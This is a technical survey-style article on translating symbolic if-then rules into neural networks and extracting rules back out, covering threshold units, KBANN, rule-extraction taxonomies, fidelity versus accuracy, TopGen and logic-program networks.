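# Mapping rules onto neural networks and extracting rules from them

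## Rules, threshold units and the two directions of translation

Rule mapping and rule extraction translate between symbolic rules and artificial neural networks in opposite directions. Rule mapping starts from a set of if-then rules, such as those a doctor might write for a diagnosis, and builds a network whose units and connections represent parts of those rules. Rule extraction starts from a trained network and produces rules that describe what it computes. Researchers have worked on both since the late 1980s because rules and networks have complementary strengths. People can read and check rules, but hand-written rules are often incomplete or slightly wrong. Training on examples can correct a network automatically, but the result is a set of numbers that people can't read directly.

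### Units, layers and thresholds

A neural network consists of simple processing units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function to produce its output. In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the features of a case, one or more hidden layers transform them, and the output layer gives the prediction. A recurrent network also has connections that loop back.

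The simplest activation function is a step. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a threshold θ, the unit outputs 1 (it is active) if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

and outputs 0 otherwise. Many texts move the threshold to the left-hand side and add a bias b to the sum, so that the unit is active when the total exceeds zero. The bias is then the threshold with its sign reversed: a threshold of 1.5 is a bias of −1.5. Usage in this literature is loose. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, writes "bias=11" beside a unit whose weighted input has to exceed 11, which is a threshold. From here on, "threshold" always means the value to exceed.

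Gradient descent is the usual way of finding the weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of training examples. Backpropagation works backwards from the output layer to compute how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A step function doesn't work for this because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so trainable networks use smoother functions. A common one is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted input minus the threshold. It rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals 0.5 when the weighted input equals the threshold.

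### A threshold unit as a logic gate

A propositional rule joins statements that are either true or false. "If there is smoke and there is heat, then sound the alarm" has two antecedents (smoke, heat) and one consequent (alarm). Antecedents can be joined by conjunction ("and") or disjunction ("or", which includes the case where both hold), and each can be negated ("not"). An M-of-N rule is satisfied when at least M of its N antecedents are true.

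A unit might have three inputs, one each for a smoke, a heat and a gas sensor. Each input is 1 when its sensor is triggered and 0 otherwise, and every weight is 1, so the weighted input is the number of triggered sensors. Which rule the unit computes therefore depends only on its threshold.

| Threshold | The unit is active when | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | all three sensors are triggered | smoke AND heat AND gas |
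| 1.5 | at least two are triggered | 2 of {smoke, heat, gas} |
| 0.5 | at least one is triggered | smoke OR heat OR gas |

In general, N inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of M − 0.5 give an M-of-N rule, which is AND when M = N and OR when M = 1. Negation needs a negative weight. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1.5 give "smoke and heat and not test mode", and a single weight of −1 with a threshold of −0.5 gives "not A".

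Replacing the step function with a sigmoid makes the gate soft. With a threshold of 1.5, two triggered sensors give an output of only 0.62, which is not clearly "true". Multiplying the weights and the threshold by ten leaves the rule unchanged and raises the output to 0.993. A trainable unit therefore needs large weights to produce nearly binary outputs.

The correspondence goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They treated the firing of a neuron as a proposition, and held that the neuron's synapses and threshold determine how that proposition depends on others. In their model, a neuron fires when the number of active excitatory synapses exceeds its threshold, unless an inhibitory synapse is active. Their first theorem covers nets without loops, where a neuron fires if no inhibitory input fired and if every input fired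 in at least one group of excitatory inputs large enough to exceed the threshold. This condition is an "or" of "ands", which logicians call disjunctive normal form. Their second theorem is the converse, that a net exists for every expression of the permitted kind. Expressions that are true when all inputs are off are excluded, because neurons in the model never fire without input. Modern units don't have this limit because they can have negative thresholds.

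Stephen Kleene's *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951) presents the construction more plainly. In its model, a neuron fires when *at least* h excitatory inputs have fired, so the whole-number thresholds differ slightly from those of McCulloch and Pitts. A neuron with three excitatory inputs, two inhibitory ones and a threshold of 3 computes "J and K and L and not M and not N", while a threshold of 1 joins J, K and L with "or" instead. To build a net for a formula in disjunctive normal form, Kleene assigned one neuron to each "and" and fed their outputs into a final neuron with threshold 1. This method always works but can use more neurons than necessary. One of Kleene's examples needs 40 conjunctions when every case is written out, and two when the formula is simplified.

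The collecting layer is necessary because a single unit cannot compute some rules. A unit for "exactly one of A and B" must be inactive when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. Each weight alone must exceed θ, but then their sum also exceeds θ, and the unit is wrongly active when both inputs are on. The rule can be written as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which takes two hidden units and an output unit.

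Extracting rules from a network uses the same arithmetic in reverse. Shavlik's unit with threshold 11 has seven inputs. After some rounding, three of them (A, C and F) have weight 6.1 and the other four have weight 1.1. If at most one of A, C and F is active, the weighted input is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5. If two are active, it is at least 12.2. The four small weights therefore never affect the output, and the unit computes "2 of {A, C, F}". The M-of-N form keeps the rule short. In disjunctive normal form, the same rule takes three conjunctions, and a 5-of-10 rule takes 252.

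### Inserting, refining and extracting

Shavlik combined the two translations into a cycle that inserts rules into a network, refines them by training on examples, and extracts the refined rules.

Inserting rules into a network gives training a better starting point than random weights. The rules indicate which inputs matter, and their intermediate conclusions suggest which hidden units the network should have. Shavlik describes the initial knowledge as "worth" some number of training examples, and this knowledge is most valuable where examples are scarce or expensive. Kurfess notes in *Neural Networks and Structured Knowledge* that training may also take less time.

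A rule set from a textbook or an expert is usually only roughly right. Gradient descent can refine it by strengthening one antecedent, weakening another, or adding an input that no rule mentioned. However, training can also make the hidden units' labels inaccurate. A unit that began as "contact region" may stop representing anything in particular, or the concept may become spread over several units. Shavlik listed this shift from a localist representation (one unit per proposition) to a distributed one (each proposition as a pattern over many units) as an open problem, and it has remained one of the main obstacles to extracting rules from trained networks.

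Extracted rules can explain a network's decision, expose a scientific regularity in the data, or be passed to a system that works with symbols, such as a planner. In a later survey, *A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, Andrews, Tickle and Diederich add that the rules may help with debugging by identifying regions of the input space where the network is likely to fail. They caution that the algorithms of their day did not prove that a network met a specification.

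In experiments by Geoffrey Towell, rules that had gone through the full cycle did better than rules revised by purely symbolic methods. Shavlik cited these results to justify using a network even though programs exist that revise rules directly. The suggested reason is that searching continuous weights is easier than searching discrete combinations of antecedents, though Shavlik allowed that the results might be specific to the problems tested.

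The steps also work separately and in other orders. One can extract rules from a network that was not built from rules. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) extracts rules from an ordinary trained network, then compiles them into a second network, where they stay fixed.

### From connectionist expert systems to the present

Gallant's "connectionist expert systems" of 1988 used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. A routine in these systems produced propositional rules to explain their inferences, and Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field of rule extraction to that routine. Also in 1988, Saito and Nakano extracted rules from a network for medical diagnosis. Even with limits on the search, they obtained a very large number of rules for a fairly simple problem.

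By 1990 Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier had a general method for inserting rules into neural networks, KBANN (for "knowledge-based artificial neural networks"). Towell and Shavlik soon added a way to turn the trained networks back into rules that an expert could follow, which they described in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found a burst of work in the 1990s, then a decline, and a recent revival as deep learning made interpretability urgent again. They tentatively attribute the decline to waning interest in neural networks generally.

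Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) proved in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* that their extraction method was sound for rules whose conclusions can be withdrawn when new facts arrive. Later, in *Deep Logic Networks*, Tran and d'Avila Garcez extended both rule insertion and extraction to deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time. In *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2024) treat the encoding of symbolic knowledge in networks as central to neurosymbolic AI, the wider field that combines networks with symbolic systems. Other researchers have tried to design networks that make extraction trivial. AIhub (2025) published an account of one whose structure converts directly into logic, with no separate explanation step after training.

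Research has shifted towards such designs. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025: 79 on extraction, 71 on injecting knowledge during training and 123 on hybrid architectures with symbolic parts built in. Research on extraction levelled off after 2020, while research on the other two grew.

### Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic extraction

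*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the standard vocabulary for extraction methods. It classifies them along five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much of the network's internal structure the method uses, whether the network needs special training, the quality of the rules, and the computation needed to extract them. The second dimension, called translucency, is the one still in common use.

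Decompositional extraction looks, for each hidden and output unit, for the combinations of inputs that push the weighted sum over the threshold. It writes these combinations as rules and chains the rules together from the input layer to the output. This requires every unit to be more or less either on or off, so that "active" can stand for "true".

Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a black box. It runs the training data or newly sampled inputs through the network, records the outputs, and gives the labelled cases to a program that learns rules or decision trees. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying the network in this way. Because these methods need only inputs and outputs, they work on almost any kind of model.

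Eclectic, or mixed, extraction uses a network's weights or activations to guide a learning algorithm, but its rules still map inputs directly to outputs.

The borders between these categories are not sharp. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun proposed validity interval analysis, which assigns each unit a range of possible activations and narrows that range by excluding values inconsistent with the weights and biases. Andrews and colleagues call it the epitome of the pedagogical approach because its rules map inputs directly to outputs. But it uses the weights, so under the stricter black-box definition it would count as eclectic.

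### Accurate rules and faithful rules

Suppose the alarm ought to sound whenever at least two of the three sensors are triggered, but the training examples never included smoke on its own. Training ends with a weight of 2 on smoke, 1 on heat and 1 on gas, and a threshold of 1.5. The unit now sounds the alarm for smoke alone, which is a mistake, and gets the other seven of the eight possible sensor readings right. Here are three candidate sets of rules for it:

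| Alarm if | Accuracy | Fidelity | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of {smoke, heat, gas} | 8/8 | 7/8 | yes | no |
| smoke, or (heat and gas) | 7/8 | 8/8 | yes | yes |
| smoke, or heat | 6/8 | 7/8 | no | yes |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules give the *correct* answer. Fidelity is the share in which they give the *network's* answer. In Zhou's notation, with f_R for the rules, f_N for the network and h for the function it should have learned,

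fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

over the test cases x. The 2-of-3 rule is perfectly accurate and still unfaithful. It describes the alarm that somebody wanted, and a safety inspector who relied on it would never learn that smoke alone sets off the real one.

Soundness and completeness are all-or-nothing properties. A set of rules is sound if every rule holds in the network, and complete if everything the network computes follows from the rules (in the table, every case in which the network sounds the alarm). The 2-of-3 rule is sound, because any two sensors activate the unit, but incomplete, because it misses smoke alone. The rule "smoke, or heat" is complete, because it covers every alarm, but unsound, because it wrongly adds one for heat alone. Some authors use the terms differently. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, for example, define completeness as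 the proportion of input examples that the rules cover.

Whenever the network makes a mistake, the rules can match the network or the truth, but not both. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argued that researchers had been mixing two goals. Someone who wants a good, readable classifier should seek accuracy and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to know how a given network works should do the reverse. That seems right, and it affects how to read reported results. On a breast cancer dataset, Alsowail and colleagues extracted 14 rules and found that deleting three of them raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.92, against 0.94 for the network. The smaller set is a better classifier, but it may not describe the network better, because with two classes, accuracies of 0.92 and 0.94 are compatible with agreement on 86% to 98% of cases.

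Comprehensibility is the hardest of these qualities to measure, so researchers usually measure size instead, counting the rules and the antecedents in each. By this measure, one 5-of-10 rule is far simpler than the 252 conjunctions it replaces, though a reader may find any one of those conjunctions easier to check against a case. Shavlik asked for a better measure in 1992, but Alsowail and colleagues still score their rules by number and length.

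## Turning a set of rules into a network and training it

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) set out the full KBANN procedure and tested it on two problems from molecular biology. They credited McCulloch and Pitts, and Kleene, with translating rules into units, and added the idea of training the resulting network.

KBANN needs a list of the features that describe each case, a set of rules, and a set of labelled examples. Each part of the rules corresponds to a part of the network:

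| In the rules | In the network |
|---|---|
| Facts about the case | Input units |
| Intermediate conclusions, which other rules use as antecedents | Hidden units |
| Final conclusions | Output units |
| Links from antecedents to consequents | Connections and their weights |

The rules must be propositional, meaning they contain no variables. No conclusion may depend on itself, even indirectly, because that would create a loop in the network. KBANN turns intermediate conclusions into hidden units. If the rules go straight from inputs to final conclusions, the network has few hidden units and can learn little more than a single layer could.

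### The seven steps

Here are five rules for a building's alarm system. They have the same shape as Towell and Shavlik's own example:

- evacuate if danger and occupied
- danger if smoke and heat
- danger if gas and valve open and fan off
- occupied if working hours and not holiday
- working hours if weekday and daytime

KBANN turns them into a network as follows:

1. Rewrite rules that share a consequent. "Danger" has two rules, so KBANN invents two propositions, danger₁ and danger₂, and gives each the antecedents of one rule. It then adds "danger if danger₁" and "danger if danger₂".
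2. Create a unit for each proposition and a connection for each dependency. Set the weights and thresholds so that the network gives the same answers as the rules.
3. Number the units by level, which is the length of the longest path down to an input. Danger₁, danger₂ and "working hours" are at level 1, "danger" and "occupied" at level 2, and "evacuate" at level 3.
4. Add spare hidden units, if the user asks for them and chooses their levels.
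5. Add input units for features that no rule mentions but that an expert considers relevant.
6. Wherever two units at neighbouring levels have no connection, add one with weight zero.
7. Add a small random number to every weight and threshold. The change is too small to affect the answers, but without it, units that start out identical could stay identical throughout training.

Steps 3 to 7 let training correct the rules. A zero-weight connection is a potential antecedent, and training can add it to the rule by raising the weight. If the user marks a rule as definitional, KBANN freezes its weights and adds no connections to it.

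Step 1 is necessary because one unit can't represent both rules for "danger". If a single unit with threshold θ received all five inputs directly, the weights of smoke and heat would have to add up to more than θ, and so would those of gas, valve open and fan off. All five weights would then add up to more than 2θ. If the same inputs were split into {smoke, gas} and {heat, valve open, fan off}, the weights of at least one group would therefore exceed θ, and that group would activate the unit without satisfying either rule. With a separate unit for each rule, neither group activates a unit.

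### Weights, thresholds and fading activations

KBANN uses the AND, OR and NOT gates described earlier and multiplies every weight and threshold by the same number, w. Positive antecedents therefore have weight w and negated ones −w. The threshold is (P − ½)w for a conjunction with P positive antecedents, and w/2 for a disjunction. Towell and Shavlik usually set w to 4, which they found worked well in practice.

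The rule "A if B and C and D and not E" has three positive antecedents, so its threshold is 2.5 × 4 = 10. When B, C and D are 1 and E is 0, the weighted input is 12, which exceeds the threshold by 2, and the sigmoid gives 0.88. If one condition fails, either because B is 0 or E is 1, the weighted input is 8 and the output is 0.12. These outputs, and the others in this part of the section, are calculated from Towell and Shavlik's settings, not reported by them.

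A unit at the next level receives 0.88 instead of 1. In the alarm network, suppose there is smoke and heat in the daytime on a weekday that isn't a holiday, and the other inputs are 0. According to the rules, the answer is "evacuate".

| Unit | Computes | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| danger₁ | smoke AND heat | 6 | 0.88 |
| danger₂ | gas AND valve open AND fan off | 10 | 0.00 |
| working hours | weekday AND daytime | 6 | 0.88 |
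| danger | danger₁ OR danger₂ | 2 | 0.82 |
| occupied | working hours AND NOT holiday | 2 | 0.82 |
| evacuate | danger AND occupied | 6 | 0.64 |

The network still gives the right answer, but with much less confidence than at the first level. In a longer chain of two-antecedent conjunctions, the outputs at successive levels would be 0.88, 0.74, 0.48 and 0.10, so the network would treat a true conclusion as false from the third level onwards.

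Rules with many antecedents fail sooner. When all the antecedents of a conjunction are perfectly satisfied, its weighted input exceeds its threshold by 2. Each antecedent with a value of 0.88 instead of 1 reduces that margin by 4 × 0.12, or about 0.48. With four such antecedents, the unit's output is just above one half. With five, the weighted input is 17.6 against a threshold of 18, and the output is 0.41. Disjunctions have the opposite problem. Five false antecedents with values of 0.12 give a weighted input of 2.4 against a threshold of 2, and the output is 0.59 when it should be near 0.

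A network of step units would match the rules exactly. With sigmoid units, whether the match is exact depends on w, the number of antecedents and the depth of the rules. Towell and Shavlik write that the new network responds "in exactly the same manner as the rules", but their informal argument for sigmoid units assumes that every incoming activation is close to 0 or 1, and with w = 4 this can fail after a single layer. Raising w to 10 fixes the five-antecedent case, where the output becomes 0.99, and later methods calculate how large the weights must be to guarantee correctness.

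Larger weights make a network follow its rules more closely, but they also make it harder to correct. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each hidden unit by the slope of its sigmoid, a(1 − a), where a is the unit's activation. At the first level this slope is 0.105 when w = 4 and 0.0066 when w = 10, which is 16 times smaller. A modest w seems a sensible compromise for KBANN, since the rules are only a starting point, but it would be a poor choice if the untrained network had to compute a deep set of rules reliably.

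### Training a network that starts out confident

An ordinary network starts with small random weights, and its outputs are near one half. A KBANN network can start with outputs near 0 or 1, some of them wrong. The usual squared error, ½(d − a)², where d is the desired output, corrects such mistakes very slowly. Its error signal at an output unit is

(a − d) · a(1 − a).

If the right answer is 1 and the network outputs 0.01, the size of this signal is 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.01. An undecided output of 0.5 would produce a signal of 0.125, so the confidently wrong unit gets about a thirteenth of the correction that the undecided one gets. This can be an advantage in ordinary networks because it stops a few mislabelled examples from undoing what the network has learned. But if a network starts with wrong rules, it makes those rules harder to correct.

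Towell and Shavlik therefore used the cross-entropy error,

−[d log a + (1 − d) log(1 − a)],

summed over the output units. The factor a(1 − a) cancels, and the signal is simply a − d, apart from a constant that depends on the base of the logarithm. The confidently wrong output now produces a signal of 0.99. In their experience, this shortened training and improved accuracy on new examples. It does not remove the slope factor at the hidden units, though, so intermediate conclusions with saturated activations remain slow to change.

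Depth makes this worse. At a time when most networks had one hidden layer, a rule set with several levels of intermediate conclusions produced a network with several. In *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1994) listed the weakening of the error signal in such networks as an open problem and asked whether the rules themselves could help direct the signal.

Training can also pull a network away from rules that were correct. To discourage this, one can add a penalty to the error:

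λ Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)² / (1 + (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²)

Here wᵢ⁰ is the initial value of weight i, and λ sets the importance of the original rules relative to the examples. Each weight's contribution to the penalty at first grows with the square of its change, then levels off at λ. Moving one weight by 3 adds 0.9λ, while moving nine weights by 1 adds 4.5λ, so the penalty favours a few large revisions over many small ones. Its main purpose is to keep the trained network interpretable. The 1994 experiments did not use it because they did not include rule extraction.

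### Promoters and splice junctions

The first test problem was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene, where the protein RNA polymerase attaches. Each example is a sequence of 57 nucleotides (the letters A, G, C and T), and four input units encode each position. The data set contains 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. Michiel Noordewier had derived 14 rules from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter must have a "contact" region and a "conformation" region, and the contact region must have one pattern about 35 positions before the gene and another about 10 positions before it.

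These rules recognise none of the 53 promoters, and are right about half of the examples only because they classify every example as a non-promoter. But *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* reports that one M-of-N reading of the same rules classifies 93.4% of the 106 examples correctly without any learning. The average over all such readings is 76.5%. The rules mostly had the right patterns but required too exact a match, which training can fix by adjusting weights and thresholds.

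In the first published test, the researchers trained on 105 examples, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for all 106 examples. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1990) lists 4 errors for KBANN and 8 for an ordinary network with one hidden layer. A method that the biologist Michael O'Neill devised by hand made 12 errors, and the decision-tree program ID3 made 19.

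Towell and Shavlik later repeated the comparison with 11 orderings of the examples and 10 sets of initial weights, training 11,660 networks of each kind. They averaged the outputs of the 10 networks and counted an example as an error only if it was misclassified in most of the orderings. This scoring lowers every method's error rate, though by different amounts. KBANN did better than all six methods that learned from examples alone. The comparison with one of them, PEBLS, is less certain than the others because its developers had reported only four errors on these data, and Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce that result with their own version of the program.

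They also compared KBANN with two programs that revise rules directly, EITHER and Labyrinth-k. KBANN's error rate on promoters was consistently at least five percentage points lower. Part of this advantage came from backpropagation, which was also more accurate than the other programs' underlying learning methods when none of them had rules. But KBANN also improved on plain backpropagation by a larger proportion than either program improved on its underlying method, so it seems to have made better use of the rules.

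The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the segments a cell keeps in a gene's message (exons) and the segments it cuts out (introns). Given 60 nucleotides, the network has to classify the middle as an exon-to-intron boundary, an intron-to-exon boundary, or neither. There are 3,190 examples, half of them "neither". Noordewier's 23 rules classify 61% correctly, but this too is mostly the result of answering "neither". They find 40% of the intron-to-exon boundaries and only 3% of the exon-to-intron boundaries.

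Here KBANN was only slightly better than PEBLS and the ordinary network when each had 900 training examples. To see how KBANN's advantage depended on the amount of data, Towell and Shavlik set aside a quarter of the examples for testing and trained on larger and larger portions of the rest.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for testing | 26 | 798 |
| Largest training set | 80 | about 2,400 |
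| KBANN's error rate, small training sets | about 20 points lower | about 20 points lower |
| KBANN's error rate, largest training set | about 4 points lower | 2 points higher |

On promoters, KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. On splice junctions, KBANN needed about a third as many examples as the ordinary network to approach its final error rate. With enough data, though, the ordinary network overtook KBANN. In this experiment, which used simple averages, KBANN was already 1.2 points behind at 900 examples. KBANN's small lead in the earlier comparison therefore depended on how errors were counted.

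Towell and Shavlik suggested two explanations for the loss. The first is that the splice-junction rules have few intermediate conclusions, so they give the network little useful structure. The second is that the rules may keep the network close to a poor solution that an ordinary network can move away from. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) reported separate evidence for the first explanation in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. They added five hidden units to the splice-junction network, each connected to a window of up to 20 nucleotides and to one output. The error rate fell, which suggests that the original network had lacked units it needed.

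The learning curves also indicate that rule mapping is most worthwhile when data are scarce, because its advantage shrinks as data accumulate. In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, Mooney and Shavlik (2021) acknowledge that this line of research never had the lasting impact of some other work of its time. They don't explain why, but the method was likely to become less competitive as datasets grew.

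### Structure or initial weights

The rules give a KBANN network both its layout and its initial weights. To separate their effects, Towell and Shavlik copied each promoter network and replaced all the weights and thresholds that came from the rules with random values within 0.5 of zero. The copies kept the layout, but they trained more slowly than the KBANN networks and made more errors. They were also slightly less accurate than ordinary networks, but that difference was not statistically significant.

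The next experiment tested whether the rules help mainly by identifying the relevant inputs. The researchers took an ordinary network with one hidden layer and connected it only to the nucleotide positions that appear in the rules, which left about a quarter of the usual connections. This network did worse than both KBANN and a fully connected network. They then restored the missing connections at random, 5% at a time. The network beat the fully connected one after the first 5% were restored. It did best with 15% restored, but was still significantly worse than KBANN.

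Directing a network towards roughly the right inputs helps, provided that it can also use others, but this accounts for only part of KBANN's advantage. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the layout and the weights work in combination. They inferred this by elimination, because no experiment could give a network KBANN's initial weights without its layout. The inference is plausible, because a hidden unit for "contact" is useful from the start only if the layout includes it and its weights make it detect something like contact.

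### Damaged rules

KBANN is meant for imperfect rules, so Towell and Shavlik damaged the promoter rules in five ways and compared the trained networks with ordinary networks.

| Damage | Effect on the trained network |
|---|---|
| Reversing antecedents (A becomes not A) | worse than an ordinary network after 30% damage |
| Dropping antecedents | less harmful than reversing them |
| Adding irrelevant antecedents | still better than an ordinary network at 50% |
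| Deleting rules | still better with up to 10% deleted |
| Adding random rules | little effect |

They advised including any rule or antecedent that might be useful, since irrelevant ones do little harm, but leaving out anything definitely false. The evidence for the first half of this advice is weaker than it looks. The random rules had four antecedents on average, and each nucleotide has four possible values, so a typical rule matches about one sequence in 256. With 106 examples, most of the added rules probably never applied. A wrong rule that often applied could do much more damage.

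Both original rule sets were also too strict, and Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN works best with such rules. They did not know this when they chose the test problems. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well KBANN works with rules that are too permissive.

### Fu's mapping: one connection for each rule

Li-Min Fu had tried to repair faulty rules with backpropagation before Towell and Shavlik, but used a different mapping. KBANN represents a rule as a unit together with its incoming connections, whereas *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty* (Fu, 2013; the paper dates from 1988 and went online in 2013) describes a system in which a rule is a single connection. The nodes at its two ends are the rule's premise and conclusion, and its weight is how strongly the premise supports the conclusion. Activations are degrees of belief. This mapping suits expert systems such as MYCIN,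 an early program for medical diagnosis, whose rules come with numerical certainties. KBANN has no way to express that one rule is more certain than another.

Backpropagation requires differentiable functions, so Fu replaced "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. If a rule of strength 0.9 has two antecedents with beliefs 0.8 and 0.5, the premise has a belief of 0.4 and the rule contributes 0.36 to its conclusion. Training then changes the rules' strengths, and Fu deletes any rule whose strength falls below a cutoff (0.2 in systems like MYCIN). This is safe if the system already rounds beliefs below the cutoff to zero, because such a rule could never have affected a conclusion.

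Fu's network can also help show whether an error comes from the rules or the data. Each input has a node for the observed value connected to a node for the actual value. Fu trains the network once with the rules frozen, once with these input connections frozen, and once with everything free to change. If the error disappears only when the input connections can change, the observation was probably wrong.

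Fu tested the method on a system for diagnosing jaundice, with 50 rules and 20 patient cases that those rules diagnosed correctly. In ten experiments, a medical expert supplied between one and ten false rules. Training removed most of them, leaving at most two, and never deleted any of the original 50. Average accuracy rose from 78.5% to 95.5%. The experiment shows that backpropagation can find the faulty rules in an otherwise correct system. But Fu measured accuracy on the same 20 cases that the network had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how well the repaired system would diagnose new patients.

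Fu's method can change the strengths of rules and delete rules, but it can't create them. A new rule would need an existing connection, and Fu considered it impractical to connect every unit to every other except in small systems. Towell and Shavlik objected that a version Fu published in 1989 used non-differentiable functions for disjunctions, so different layers needed different learning methods and the system could not benefit from general improvements in network training.

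### TopGen: adding units for missing rules

KBANN can add an antecedent to a rule by strengthening a zero-weight connection, but it has no spare unit for a missing rule unless the user provided one in step 4. Without one, training may force an existing unit to represent the missing rule as well as its own. Opitz and Shavlik (1993), in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, warned that this can corrupt rules that were correct at the start.

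More data does not solve the problem. In *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, Opitz and Shavlik started with a small rule set that had two rules for a proposition b, and added a third rule, "b if not d and e and g", to the target. Even when trained on every possible example, the KBANN network built from the original rules could not fully learn which examples made the final conclusion true.

Their algorithm TopGen adds units where the network seems to need them. It first trains the KBANN network. It then uses the training examples to count, for each unit, how often the unit appears to be wrongly inactive (a false negative) or wrongly active (a false positive). Where the counts point to a problem, TopGen makes one of four changes:

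| Existing unit | Too many false negatives | Too many false positives |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Add a new unit below it as another alternative | Put an AND above it that also requires a new unit |
| AND | Put an OR above it that also accepts a new unit | Add a new unit below it as another antecedent |

The changes for false negatives work like adding a rule, and those for false positives work like adding a condition. The new unit has connections to all the inputs, and training determines what it detects. TopGen trains each modified network and places it in a queue. It then expands the best network in the queue, which *Data-Driven Theory Refinement Algorithms* describes as the one with the highest accuracy on a separate set of examples.

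Opitz and Shavlik tested TopGen on splice junctions, on a later promoter set with 936 examples and 31 rules, and on ribosome-binding sites, another kind of signal in DNA. On average, TopGen enlarged the promoter network from 31 hidden units to 40 and the splice-junction network from 21 to 28. It stopped improving after trying 10 to 30 networks because it only added to the original network.

Their next algorithm, REGENT, searched more widely. It kept a population of 20 networks and combined parts of different networks, trying to keep units from the same rule together. It also used TopGen's method to add units. After evaluating 500 networks, REGENT made 33% fewer errors than KBANN on promoters, 22% fewer on splice junctions and 12% fewer on ribosome-binding sites. It made 21%, 17% and 10% fewer errors than TopGen on the same tasks. TopGen alone had therefore reduced KBANN's errors by roughly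 15%, 6% and 2%.

REGENT's promoter networks had 75 hidden units on average. When Opitz and Shavlik inspected some of these networks, they found that large portions had negligible weights or duplicated other groups of units, so the number of units no longer reflected the number of rules.

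## Building a network that computes what a logic program implies

KBANN's networks only need to match their rules roughly, and those rules can't contain loops. In 1994, Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke instead started from a mathematical definition of what a set of rules implies and built a network that computes exactly that, even when the rules contain loops.

### The immediate-consequence operator

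A logic program is a finite set of rules such as "A if B and C and not D". The propositions A, B, C and D are its atoms. A rule with no antecedents is a fact. An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom. We can write it as the set of true atoms, so {A, C} means A and C are true and all other atoms are false.

The immediate-consequence operator of a program P, written T_P, turns one interpretation into another. Given an interpretation M, it returns the consequent of every rule whose antecedents hold in M:

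T_P(M) = {A : P has a rule with consequent A whose antecedents all hold in M}

*Neural logic programs and neural nets* (2024) credits this operator to van Emden and Kowalski (1976). *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) points out that the operator does not automatically keep anything from M. A fact reappears after every application because it has no antecedents that could fail, but an atom that is not the conclusion of any rule disappears after one application.

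Here is a small program:

- C if A
- C if B
- A

If nothing is true at the start, the first application of T_P gives {A} and the second gives {A, C}. The third gives {A, C} again, so this interpretation is a fixed point.

A fixed point has two properties that the meaning of a program should have. It breaks no rule, because whenever the antecedents of a rule are true, so is the consequent. It also contains no unsupported atoms, because every true atom is the consequent of some rule whose antecedents are true. In the example, the interpretation {A, B, C} breaks no rule but is not a fixed point, because no rule supports B.

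However, support can be circular. The program "a if b; b if a" has two fixed points, the empty set, where both atoms are false, and {a, b}, where each atom is supported only by the other. The meaning of a program without negation is therefore its least fixed point, which is contained in all the others.

If a program has no negation, T_P always has a least fixed point. Making more atoms true can only satisfy more rules, so a larger input to T_P never gives a smaller output. If we apply T_P repeatedly, starting from the empty set, each application keeps what the earlier ones produced and may add more. With finitely many atoms, the set must eventually stop growing, and it then contains exactly the atoms that follow from the facts. This fixed point is the least because any other fixed point contains the empty set, and so also contains everything that T_P produces from it.

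### One hidden unit for each rule

Bader and Hitzler, in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, describe the key idea of the 1994 construction as encoding the operator instead of the program itself. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, give a revised version of it, which uses step units:

1. Create an input unit and an output unit for every atom, each with a threshold of 0.5.
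2. Create a hidden unit for every rule, and connect it to the output unit of the rule's consequent with weight 1.
3. Connect the input units of the rule's antecedents to the hidden unit, with weight 1 for a positive antecedent and −1 for a negated one.
4. Set the hidden unit's threshold to l − 0.5, where l is the number of positive antecedents.
5. Connect each output unit back to the input unit of the same atom with weight 1.

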